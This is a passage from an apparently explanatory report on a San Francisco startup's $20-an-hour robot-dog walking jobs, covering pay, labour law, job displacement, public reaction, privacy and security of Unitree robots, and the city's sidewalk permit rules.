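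Better software wouldn't reduce Dimensional's labor costs as long as a walker went out with every robot. Even if the agent needed only two minutes of steering an hour instead of 30, someone would still have to be there for the full hour. To send a robot out without a walker, the company would need it to detect most of its own mistakes, stop somewhere safe and call for help.

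## What the work pays and what kind of job it is

Dimensional's $20 an hour was 39 cents above San Francisco's minimum wage in October 2026. The minimum had risen to $19.61 on July 1, according to the city's Office of Labor Standards Enforcement. It covers temporary and part-time employees who work at least two hours a week, so a single outing with a robot dog would be enough to qualify.

A walker earned $80 before tax for a four-hour outing, which was $1.56 more than the legal minimum of $78.44. A six-hour outing paid $120 before tax, which was $2.34 more than the minimum of $117.66.

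Even that margin may disappear in July 2027. Roy (2026) reported in the San Francisco Chronicle that the city's minimum wage was $19.18 for the first half of the year, so the July increase was 43 cents. Another increase of that size would bring the minimum to $20.04, and Dimensional could no longer legally pay an employee the advertised rate. Roy also reported that fast-food workers in California earn at least $20 an hour, so a beginner could have earned the same money in a fast-food job.

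### Living on $20 an hour

The pay of $20 an hour is far below what a single adult needs in San Francisco. SmartAsset's *Salary Needed to Live Comfortably in U.S. Cities* (2026) puts a comfortable income for a single adult there at $134,950 a year. It assumes that half of this goes to basics such as housing, food, transportation and taxes, as measured by a living wage calculated at MIT. That half is $67,475 a year, or $32.44 an hour for full-time work. The same calculation for New York gives $38.21, exactly the living wage that MIT (2026) publishes for that city, so the San Francisco figure is probably right.

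At $20 an hour, a walker would have to work about 65 hours a week, every week of the year, to reach the living wage. That is 13 five-hour outings a week.

Rent is the main reason. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Out of Reach* (2026) estimates that a household in the San Francisco area has to earn $69.31 an hour to rent a two-bedroom home without spending more than 30% of its income, which implies a rent of about $3,600 a month. A full-time walker would earn $3,467 a month before tax.

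Dimensional advertised a part-time job, though, and probably didn't expect anyone to live on it. A student or someone between jobs would be more likely to compare it with other casual work, most obviously walking real dogs.

### Robot dogs and real dogs

Walking real dogs seems to pay better per hour of walking. Rover's *Dog Walking In Russian Hill*, a page on a site where owners book walkers, gives a median price of about $26 per walk in that San Francisco neighborhood in June 2026. The standard walk lasts 30 minutes. Without the 11% booking fee, the price would be about $23.40. If Rover also kept a fifth of that, the walker would receive a little under $19.

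Two such walks in an hour would pay more than $37, but the dogs would have to live next door to each other. If each job took 56 minutes including travel, the walker would earn $20 an hour, the same as for walking a robot. Dimensional offered several hours of paid work in one block and didn't expect walkers to find their own customers.

Care.com's *How much does a dog walker cost in Daly City, CA?* (2026) gives an average starting rate of $23.64 an hour in Daly City, which borders San Francisco, and $19.89 across California. These are asking rates, and some walkers may accept less or have few bookings. Indeed's *Dog walker salary in United States* (2026) puts the national average at $19.87 an hour, based on job postings. Its list of the highest-paying employers starts with a pet store at $208,000 a year, so the data evidently contains some errors.

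Official wage data is more reliable but covers broader groups. Animal caretakers in the San Francisco area earned an average of $21.20 an hour in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, when the city's minimum wage was $16.99. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages in San Francisco-Oakland-Fremont* (2026) gives an average of $48.19 an hour for all workers in the area in May 2025. High salaries in technology and finance raise that average.

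| Work | Place and date | Dollars per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Walking a robot dog | San Francisco, October 2026 | 20.00 | Advertised wage |
| Any job at the legal minimum | San Francisco, from July 2026 | 19.61 | Legal floor |
| Walking real dogs | Daly City, June 2026 | 23.64 | Average starting rate |
| Walking real dogs | California, June 2026 | 19.89 | Average starting rate |
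| Walking real dogs | United States, June 2026 | 19.87 | Average from job postings |
| Caring for animals | San Francisco area, May 2023 | 21.20 | Average wage |
| All occupations | San Francisco area, May 2025 | 48.19 | Average wage |

Dimensional paid about the national rate for ordinary dog walking, although nearly everything costs more in San Francisco. The wage was low for the area but not unusual for work that requires no experience.

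### Employee or independent contractor

The minimum wage protects only employees. California presumes that a worker is an employee, and a company that wants to treat someone as an independent contractor usually has to pass what lawyers call the ABC test. It must prove all of the following:

- **A:** The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
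- **B:** The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- **C:** The worker is customarily engaged in an independent trade or business of the same kind.

The California Supreme Court adopted the test in 2018, and the legislature wrote it into law the next year.

Dimensional would have trouble showing that it didn't control the work. It offered to train the walkers, supplied the robots and, judging by Compton's description, chose the routes. A company may tell a contractor what result it wants, but Dimensional apparently also decided how and where people would do the work. Its case would be stronger if walkers could pick their own streets and hours.

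The court gave two examples to explain a company's usual course of business. A plumber who fixes a leak in a shop's bathroom is working outside the shop's usual business, while a seamstress who sews dresses at home from a clothing maker's cloth and patterns is working within the clothing maker's. The robot walker has more in common with the seamstress, because Dimensional uses the walks to test or train its software. The company could still argue that its business is writing software and that walking robots is incidental to it.

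The requirement that workers have an independent trade is probably the hardest for Dimensional to meet. The company asked for people with no robot experience, and someone who learned to drive the robot in its training session is unlikely to have a robot-walking business.

A worker is an employee if any part of the test isn't met. If the job worked as advertised, the walkers were very probably employees, regardless of the label in their contracts.

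California's law has an exception that specifically mentions dog walking. An agency that refers customers to independent dog walkers can avoid the ABC test if it meets a list of conditions, including that the walkers set or negotiate their own rates. A booking site might qualify for this exception, but Dimensional set the rate itself and was also the customer.

No account of the job describes a contract, a tax form or an insurance policy. 紫牛新闻 calls the walkers part-time staff, which is consistent with their being employees but may only be the reporter's wording. A staffing agency could also have been the formal employer.

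The promise to pay after every shift doesn't show that the job is gig work, because employees can be owed same-day pay too. In 2006 the California Supreme Court ruled that when an employer hires someone for a single day, it owes the wages as soon as that day's work is done. The case involved a hair model who had waited more than two months for L'Oréal to pay her $500. If Dimensional hired people one outing at a time, the law may have required it to pay them the same day.

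### Breaks, expenses and injuries

In California, an employee who works a four-hour or six-hour shift is generally entitled to one paid ten-minute rest break. A shift of more than five hours also requires a 30-minute meal break, which can be unpaid, but the worker and the company can agree to skip it if the shift is no longer than six hours. A six-hour shift with an unpaid meal break would pay $110 instead of $120.

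During a rest break, the worker must be free of all duties. The California Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in 2016 against a security company that made guards keep their radios on. A walker who watches a $2,000 robot while eating is still working. Dimensional would have to send someone to mind the robot, let the walker leave it somewhere secure, or pay an extra hour's wages for the missed break.

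Employees also have some protection when equipment fails. If an employer sends someone home after less than half of a scheduled shift, it generally owes them pay for half the shift, with a minimum of two hours and a maximum of four. If a robot overheated an hour into a six-hour outing and Dimensional had no replacement, an employee would be owed $60, while a contractor might receive $20, depending on the contract.

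Walkers can steer the robots with a phone app, and a California employer that requires people to use their own phones for work has to pay a reasonable share of the phone bill. Contractors normally pay their own costs. They also owe both halves of the federal payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare, which would leave about $17.17 of each $20 before income tax. An employee would owe only one half and keep $18.47. The difference of about $1.30 an hour is more than three times the amount by which the pay exceeds the minimum wage.

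The difference matters most if someone gets hurt, for example while carrying a robot back to the office. The US government's workplace safety researchers set a limit of 51 pounds for lifting under ideal conditions, so the 33 pounds in the advertisement is not extreme for one lift. But ideal conditions include a compact load with good handles, held close to the body. A robot dog has four loose legs, and its motors may be too hot to touch after overheating. The walker might also have to carry it up a hill.

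California employers must have workers' compensation insurance. If an employee strains their back lifting the robot, the insurance pays for medical care even if nobody was at fault, and it usually replaces about two-thirds of lost wages during recovery. A contractor would have to rely on their own health insurance or show that Dimensional was legally responsible. For someone earning $80 to $120 an outing, one emergency room visit could cost more than they earn from a month of walks.

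### Other jobs that produce data for robots

The job most physically similar to Dimensional's may be one that Tesla advertised in 2024 for Optimus, its humanoid robot. Business Insider reported that Tesla offered $25.25 to $48 an hour to people who would wear motion-capture suits, which record how the body moves. Applicants had to be able to walk for more than seven hours a day carrying up to 30 pounds, and they had to be between 5 feet 7 inches and 5 feet 11 inches tall, presumably so their movements would suit the robot's body. Tesla's job was full-time with benefits, and its lowest rate was about a quarter higher than Dimensional's.

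The suits did not last long. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Tesla was moving to ordinary video, with workers wearing cameras while they did simple tasks. The workers' job changed because Tesla considered video a better way to collect data. The robot had not yet learned to do their work.

Filming chores requires even less equipment. MIT Technology Review reported in 2026 on people who strap phones to their heads and record themselves doing housework for the data company Micro1. Micro1 has hired thousands of contractors in more than 50 countries. One of them, a medical student in Nigeria, earned $15 an hour, which is less than Dimensional's rate but buys much more in Nigeria than $20 does in San Francisco. In 2026, the restaurant delivery company DoorDash also began paying its couriers to film household tasks. Slabbekoorn mentions private chefs who wear recording devices while they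 cook, but doesn't say what they earn.

Some of this work takes place in offices and training centers. In Karur, India, the Los Angeles Times found an employee of the data company Objectways repeatedly folding towels with a camera on his forehead. Many of the company's more than 2,000 employees label data on computers instead. In China, workers at dozens of state-owned centers use virtual reality headsets and other controls to guide humanoid robots through tasks such as wiping a table. Few wages for these jobs have been published, so it is hard to tell how the pay compares with other local work.

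Remote operators can cost a company much less than walkers. According to Rest of World, about 60 people in Manila remotely rescue shelf-stocking robots in Tokyo. They earn $250 to $315 a month, which is less than $2 an hour if they work full time. Dimensional couldn't save money this way on its October walks because someone had to be on the sidewalk to pick up the robot.

The startup PrismaX raised $11 million to build a platform that connects robot companies with remote operators. Robotics and Automation News reported that PrismaX wants data to generate revenue for the people who produced it, but the article includes no rates. Under a plan like this, an operator might be paid again when a company reused an old recording, whereas Dimensional's advertisement offered payment only for the shift.

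Slabbekoorn describes a Dimensional grant program that gives developers a free Unitree Go2 and some engineering help to build projects of their own choosing. The walkers, by contrast, have fixed tasks, and the results belong to someone else.

The pay in these examples depends heavily on whether the company needs workers in a particular place. Dimensional and Tesla had to pay California wages because their equipment was there. Companies that only need someone to do tasks in a kitchen or watch a screen can look for workers almost anywhere.

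### Are the walkers training their replacements?

A common criticism of such jobs is that the workers are helping to eliminate their own positions. Applied to Dimensional, the argument goes like this:

1. The recordings make the company's software better at steering robots.
2. The software eventually becomes good enough to take a robot down the street alone.
3. Dimensional then stops paying people to walk its robots.
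4. The walkers do not get other work from the change that is as good as what they lost.

The recordings may not have improved the software at all. If Dimensional wanted them only as a baseline, the job would end once there were enough walks for a fair test, even if the robots never got better. Someone who did three or four outings would then lose a short temporary job, as workers do when a harvest or an election campaign ends.

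Robot scores have risen quickly, so software may eventually manage without a walker. Even then, Dimensional might need a person nearby to catch the robot's mistakes and carry it home.

Demand for walkers might also continue because every city has streets the software has not encountered. Suomela and colleagues found that new locations improved their programs much more than extra hours in old ones. Walkers in Dogpatch would benefit less than others from this, since a company that has covered their neighborhood will want to record somewhere else. Some of their work could return if the software fails for an unusual reason, such as a street closed for construction or a new robot model with different sensors.

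A more hopeful possibility is that walkers become supervisors, but the same number of robots would need far fewer of them. If Dimensional had 100 robots on the street with a walker each and later needed one supervisor for every ten, it would employ 10 people instead of 100. Its fleet would have to grow to 1,000 robots to provide as many jobs as before. The supervisors could also work remotely, from Manila for example.

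The argument is stronger for other people's jobs, such as the lifting and patrol work that Pomichter wants robots to do. A student who walks a robot dog for a few weeks may do little harm to their own job prospects while helping to build a replacement for night guards.

PrismaX's announcement contains the same conflict. Bayley Wang, the company's chief executive, said the platform would let people "work with AI rather than be replaced by it". But the company described better models as "allowing operators to replace multiple physical workers". Both statements can be true, because the people who work with the robots may not be the people whose jobs disappear. If one operator replaced three warehouse workers, one person would be working with AI, and there would be two fewer jobs overall.

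Research on earlier technology shows that this kind of loss can happen. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that in the United States between 1990 and 2007, each additional industrial robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population with a job by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Those robots were bolted down in factories and repeated the same few movements, so the estimate can't be applied directly to robot dogs. But it is evidence against the assumption that displaced workers always find equally good work.

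In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to study employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. They found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in these jobs had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. The losses were concentrated where AI mostly automated tasks rather than helping people do them. The study covered mainly office work and did not follow people whose job was to produce training data.

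A survey of 160 American data workers, published in 2025 by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, comes closer to the walkers' situation. These workers mostly work on computers, rating and labeling material for AI systems. Their median pay was $15 an hour. About half believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and more than a third thought it would replace their own. The respondents were not a random sample, and a union has an interest in publicizing bad conditions. Their answers about job replacement were also only expectations.

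This research can't establish that Dimensional's walkers will lose out, and one deleted advertisement can't show a trend. Finding one would require counting such jobs over several years and tracking what the workers did next. Official statistics are little help so far, because the federal list of occupations has no separate category for people who steer robots to collect data. A robot-dog walker would probably fall under one of the list's "all other" categories.

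## Public reaction, cameras and the rules for sidewalks

The walkers agreed to spend their shifts with a robot that records its surroundings, but the people they passed on the sidewalk had no choice about being recorded. San Francisco had faced a similar problem by 2019, when it set up a permit system for new devices because companies had put so many on its streets before the public could comment.

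### Reactions in Dogpatch

Most of the reactions on record are mild. The few people who commented on the advertisement treated it like any other job, and the resident who filmed a robot dog for the Times seemed more amused than worried. The exception was a man who visited Dimensional's office and later sent threatening texts to an employee, accusing the company of developing robots as weapons. "Have fun helping slaughter random people you scum," he wrote in a message Maxwell quotes from the Times.

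Dimensional reported the messages to the police, but the coverage doesn't mention an arrest. Pomichter told the Times that the company might face more incidents like this and would then need more patrol dogs. He may have been joking, but his patrol dog follows people, so the answer is unlikely to reassure anyone who is afraid of robots that do that.

These anecdotes can't show what most San Franciscans think. Research on similar encounters is more useful. In *What's That Robot Doing Here?* (2023), Elliott Hauser and colleagues studied how people felt about meeting a robot dog, with and without a leash and a human handler. In interviews, participants reacted well to having another person there, but their questionnaire ratings did not differ significantly between the versions. Only about 50 people took part over two rounds, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

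Hannah Pelikan, Stuart Reeves and Marina Cantarutti filmed robots among pedestrians for *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024). They found that people mostly ignored the robots or reacted only briefly, for example by making room for them. So a walk that drew no complaints may still have inconvenienced people, especially anyone who can't step aside easily.

People's reactions also depend on the robot's appearance and purpose. In April, pedestrians near San Francisco's baseball stadium stopped to stare at an art project's robot dog, which had a lifelike silicone head of Elon Musk, according to eWeek's *Creepy Elon Musk ‘Robot Dog’ Spotted Roaming San Francisco Streets* (2026). When Boston Dynamics released videos of its engineers kicking a robot dog, many viewers felt sorry for it, the communication professor David Gunkel says in Scientific American's *The NYPD’s Robot Dog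 Was a Really Bad Idea* (2021). He adds that a few years later, New Yorkers were angry to see the police using the same kind of robot.

### The fear of armed robot dogs

New York's police department leased its robot dog, a Spot nicknamed Digidog, in 2020. Officers used it only a few times, including at a hostage situation in the Bronx and a public housing building in Manhattan. Critics objected to the cost, worried about civil liberties or found it creepy, and the department ended the lease in April 2021. Gunkel thought the public housing visit was a particularly poor choice because it added an imposing machine to an already unequal encounter. He expected people would have reacted very differently if the robot had rescued someone from a fire.

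Digidog returned in 2023. Mayor Eric Adams said the police would send the 70-pound, remote-controlled robot into dangerous situations, such as a building with an armed suspect inside (Matthews, 2023, *Eric Adams hails arrival of robot police dog called ‘creepy’*). Civil liberties groups again objected, but a robot can protect officers in such situations. In 2024 a gunman in Barnstable, Massachusetts, shot a Spot that the state police had sent into a house ahead of them.

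Digidog was unarmed, but San Francisco has debated lethal police robots. In November 2022 its Board of Supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill suspects in extreme cases, for example with explosives. The board reversed the decision a week later, after protests. The proposal covered the department's existing ground robots, not robot dogs, but the vote gave people in the city good reason to take the idea of an armed robot seriously.

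Armies and private companies have already put weapons on robot dogs. Ghost Robotics displayed one with a rifle at a US Army trade show in 2021. In October 2022 six other robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, published a pledge not to arm their general-purpose robots or help anyone else do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible", and said they did not object to the existing technology that governments use for defense and law enforcement.

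The pledge has not kept weapons off Unitree's robots. In 2023, US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree Go1. The next year, an American company began selling a flamethrower mounted on what looked like a Go2, and Chinese soldiers showed rifle-carrying robot dogs during an exercise with Cambodia. Some observers identified the soldiers' robots as Unitree models too, but Unitree has said it doesn't sell to China's military.

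A buyer can add a weapon without Unitree's help, so the company may have kept its promise, but this shows how little such a promise can achieve for a $2,000 robot. A manufacturer might be able to review every customer for an expensive industrial machine, but not everyone who buys a small robot online or secondhand.

There is no evidence that Dimensional works on weapons. The civilian uses it names in its public material and interviews include security patrols. Of those uses, patrols come closest to what the man feared, because police or an army could also use software that picks out and follows a person.

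Dimensional would also have little control over such a customer. By the usual definition, an open-source license can't exclude any field of use, including military use. The company could refuse to provide support or engineers, but it couldn't stop someone from downloading dimOS and running it on an armed robot. Dimensional doesn't appear to have made a public pledge of its own. If its plans are what it says they are, it would give up little by promising not to take weapons work.

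### What the walks record about passers-by

The Go2's camera can record faces, clothing, license plates and anything visible through a ground-floor window. dimOS can store these images with the place and time, so a recording made to teach a robot to avoid pedestrians could also show that a particular person was on a particular corner at 3 p.m. The lidar data alone would rarely identify anyone.

Some images may leave the company when an agent is steering, since the standard agent's model runs on OpenAI's servers. None of the coverage explains where the company keeps the October recordings, how long it will keep them or whether it blurs faces. Blurring would probably do little harm to the data, since a robot needs to locate people but not identify them.

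People in California can generally film what is in plain view on a public street. The state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, adds duties for businesses that meet at least one of these conditions:

- They have annual revenue above $26.625 million.
- They buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 California residents or households a year.
- They earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

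Dimensional doesn't publish its revenue, but a young company with beta software probably earns much less than $26 million. If the robots recorded 500 different residents per outing, they would reach 100,000 after 200 outings, but the company would meet the law's second condition only if it bought or sold the data or passed it on for targeted advertising.

The law could apply if Dimensional sold the recordings to another robot company. Dimensional would then have to tell people they were being recorded, either beforehand or at the time, perhaps with a sign on the robot. Residents could also ask the company to delete their data, although they might find it hard to prove that they were the people in the recordings.

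Recording sound is riskier, because California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording. The law makes an exception where people should expect others to overhear, which covers a lot of talk on a sidewalk. But a robot dog standing near two people speaking quietly in a doorway might record a protected conversation. Some versions of the Go2 have a microphone, but it is unclear whether the robots recorded sound on the walks.

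### Security flaws and Chinese hardware

Even if Dimensional is careful with its recordings, someone else might be able to get into the robots. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree had shipped the Go1 with a remote-access service it had not told owners about. Anyone with the right key could look through the cameras or control the robot. Unitree said it had shut the service down.

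Later that year, the same researchers disclosed a flaw in the wireless setup of several newer models, including the Go2. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, which could then attack other robots nearby. This would be a serious problem for a company with more than 100 robot dogs, many of them presumably in the same building. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates. It is unclear whether Dimensional's robots had received the updates by October.

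If a hacked robot turned around or ran into the road, the walker would probably notice and could grab it or switch it off. But neither the walker nor the people on the sidewalk could tell if a stranger was watching through the camera.

Another team, at the security company Alias Robotics, found that Unitree's G1 humanoid regularly sent data about its condition to servers in China without notifying its owner. The finding helps explain why politicians are concerned about these robots, though it doesn't show that the Go2 sends video from American streets to China.

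In May 2025, members of a House committee on China asked federal agencies to investigate Unitree, citing possible links to the Chinese military. In September, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into imported robots and industrial machinery, which could lead to tariffs. Members of Congress have also proposed banning federal agencies from buying some Chinese robots. Such a ban would not stop a private company from using robots it already owned. Dimensional used Unitree robots openly in October 2026, and none of the coverage suggests this was illegal.

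New restrictions could still hurt the company. Its walks depend on cheap robots, and a comparable American robot dog can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Support in dimOS for several manufacturers' robots would make switching easier, but recordings from a Go2 would be less useful for a robot with a different height, camera or gait.

### Does a robot dog need a permit?

San Francisco has two sets of rules that might apply to the walks. The older one covers delivery robots, and it probably didn't apply because Dimensional's robots were recording the street, not delivering anything. The city's Public Works Code defines an autonomous delivery device as a motorized device that transports items on sidewalks for commercial purposes without a person riding on it and controlling it. A walker beside the robot wouldn't exempt it, because the definition only excludes devices controlled by a rider.

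The permit requirement would apply if the company had a robot dog carry someone's groceries. Postmates received the first permit in 2019 for a delivery robot called Serve, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Postmates gets permit to test robot delivery on San Francisco sidewalks* (2019).

The newer rule, San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 291-19* (2019), is much broader. It requires a permit to operate an "emerging technology device" on sidewalks and other public ground controlled by the Public Works department. The definition includes powered devices, "whether wheeled or non-wheeled", used for purposes such as data gathering, testing and research. One sign that a technology is "emerging" is that its maker calls it a beta or test product.

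Dimensional's project closely matches this description. A robot dog is a powered device without wheels, the company was using it to gather data, and Dimensional still labeled its software a beta in August. The ordinance doesn't limit the permit requirement to devices that steer themselves, so having a person hold the remote wouldn't obviously exempt the company.

The company could argue that the Go2 isn't new, since Unitree has sold it for years, and that a person driving it with the manufacturer's remote is using an ordinary consumer product. When a person is driving, Dimensional's beta software might only be recording. The argument would be much weaker for walks where an agent controlled the robot through dimOS.

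The ordinance doesn't mention robot dogs or define "new". Read literally, it might cover someone trying out an unusual remote-controlled toy, which the city presumably didn't intend. It is therefore unclear whether Dimensional needed a permit for walks steered by people, though the text seems to suggest that it did. No city decision on the question appears to be public, and the accounts of the walks don't mention a permit.

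The two rules make different demands:

| Requirement | Delivery devices | Emerging technology devices |
|---|---|---|
| Person nearby | An operator within 30 feet | No fixed distance |
| Top speed | 3 miles an hour | 3 miles an hour |
| Number of devices | 3 per company, 9 in the whole city | No fixed limit |
| Length of permit | 180 days, with up to two 90-day extensions | Up to 12 months, with one 12-month extension |
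| Insurance | General liability, automotive liability and workers' compensation | The same |

A Dimensional walker would satisfy the 30-foot rule, but the delivery permit would let the company test only three of its more than 100 robot dogs. Under the broader permit, the city could add conditions, such as requiring someone to stay close to the robot.

A company seeking the broader permit must first get approval for a pilot project from the city's Office of Emerging Technology. San Francisco Public Works, which runs the office, says the process includes an application, a review fee and a 20-day public comment period. The fee began as a deposit of $2,006. The company must also submit its routes and test times, instructions for stopping the device, and a privacy policy for its photos and video.

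Dimensional would then have had to post notices along its routes for 20 days before the walks. Each robot would have needed an identifier with the company's contact details. The company would also have had to give the city its test data every month, in a form that protected people's privacy, along with a list of collisions, malfunctions and complaints. These records could have shown much that the news coverage doesn't about how well the robots performed.

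Some of the operating rules would be hard for a robot dog to follow. It would have to move out of pedestrians' way, stay off narrow sidewalks and avoid interfering with curb ramps. A walker could manage most of this, but a navigation program that treats a curb ramp only as easy ground could not. The speed limit is about 1.3 meters a second, a normal walking pace, so it would rarely slow a walk.

Operating without a required permit can lead to an administrative fine of up to $1,000 a day for each violation. The ordinance protects a company's "employee or staff" from criminal penalties, so the walkers probably wouldn't have faced them. The permit also doesn't cover land controlled solely by other agencies, such as the Port of San Francisco, which owns part of the waterfront next to Dogpatch, so a long walk could cross from one agency's territory to another's.

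In August 2026, supervisors in neighboring San Mateo County unanimously passed a resolution calling for permits and emergency kill switches for commercial humanoid robots, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). The resolution may only have started the process of writing an ordinance. Either way, it wouldn't apply to robot dogs in San Francisco.

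State regulators acted that autumn against another San Francisco robot company over a different risk. On September 18, Robot Entertainment Kombat (REK) sponsored a cage match in which the YouTuber Frankie LaPenna fought three humanoid robots, one after another. A video of the match went viral, and the state ordered REK to stop holding unlicensed fights, according to Barmann's *That Humanoid Fighting Robot Startup on Van Ness* (2026). The California State Athletic Commission issued the order and warned that organizing such events without a license is a misdemeanor, according to 凤凰网's *机器人格斗公司REK举办真人与机器人笼斗赛被叫停* (2026). The commission could act without a new law about robots because it already had the power to stop unlicensed fights.
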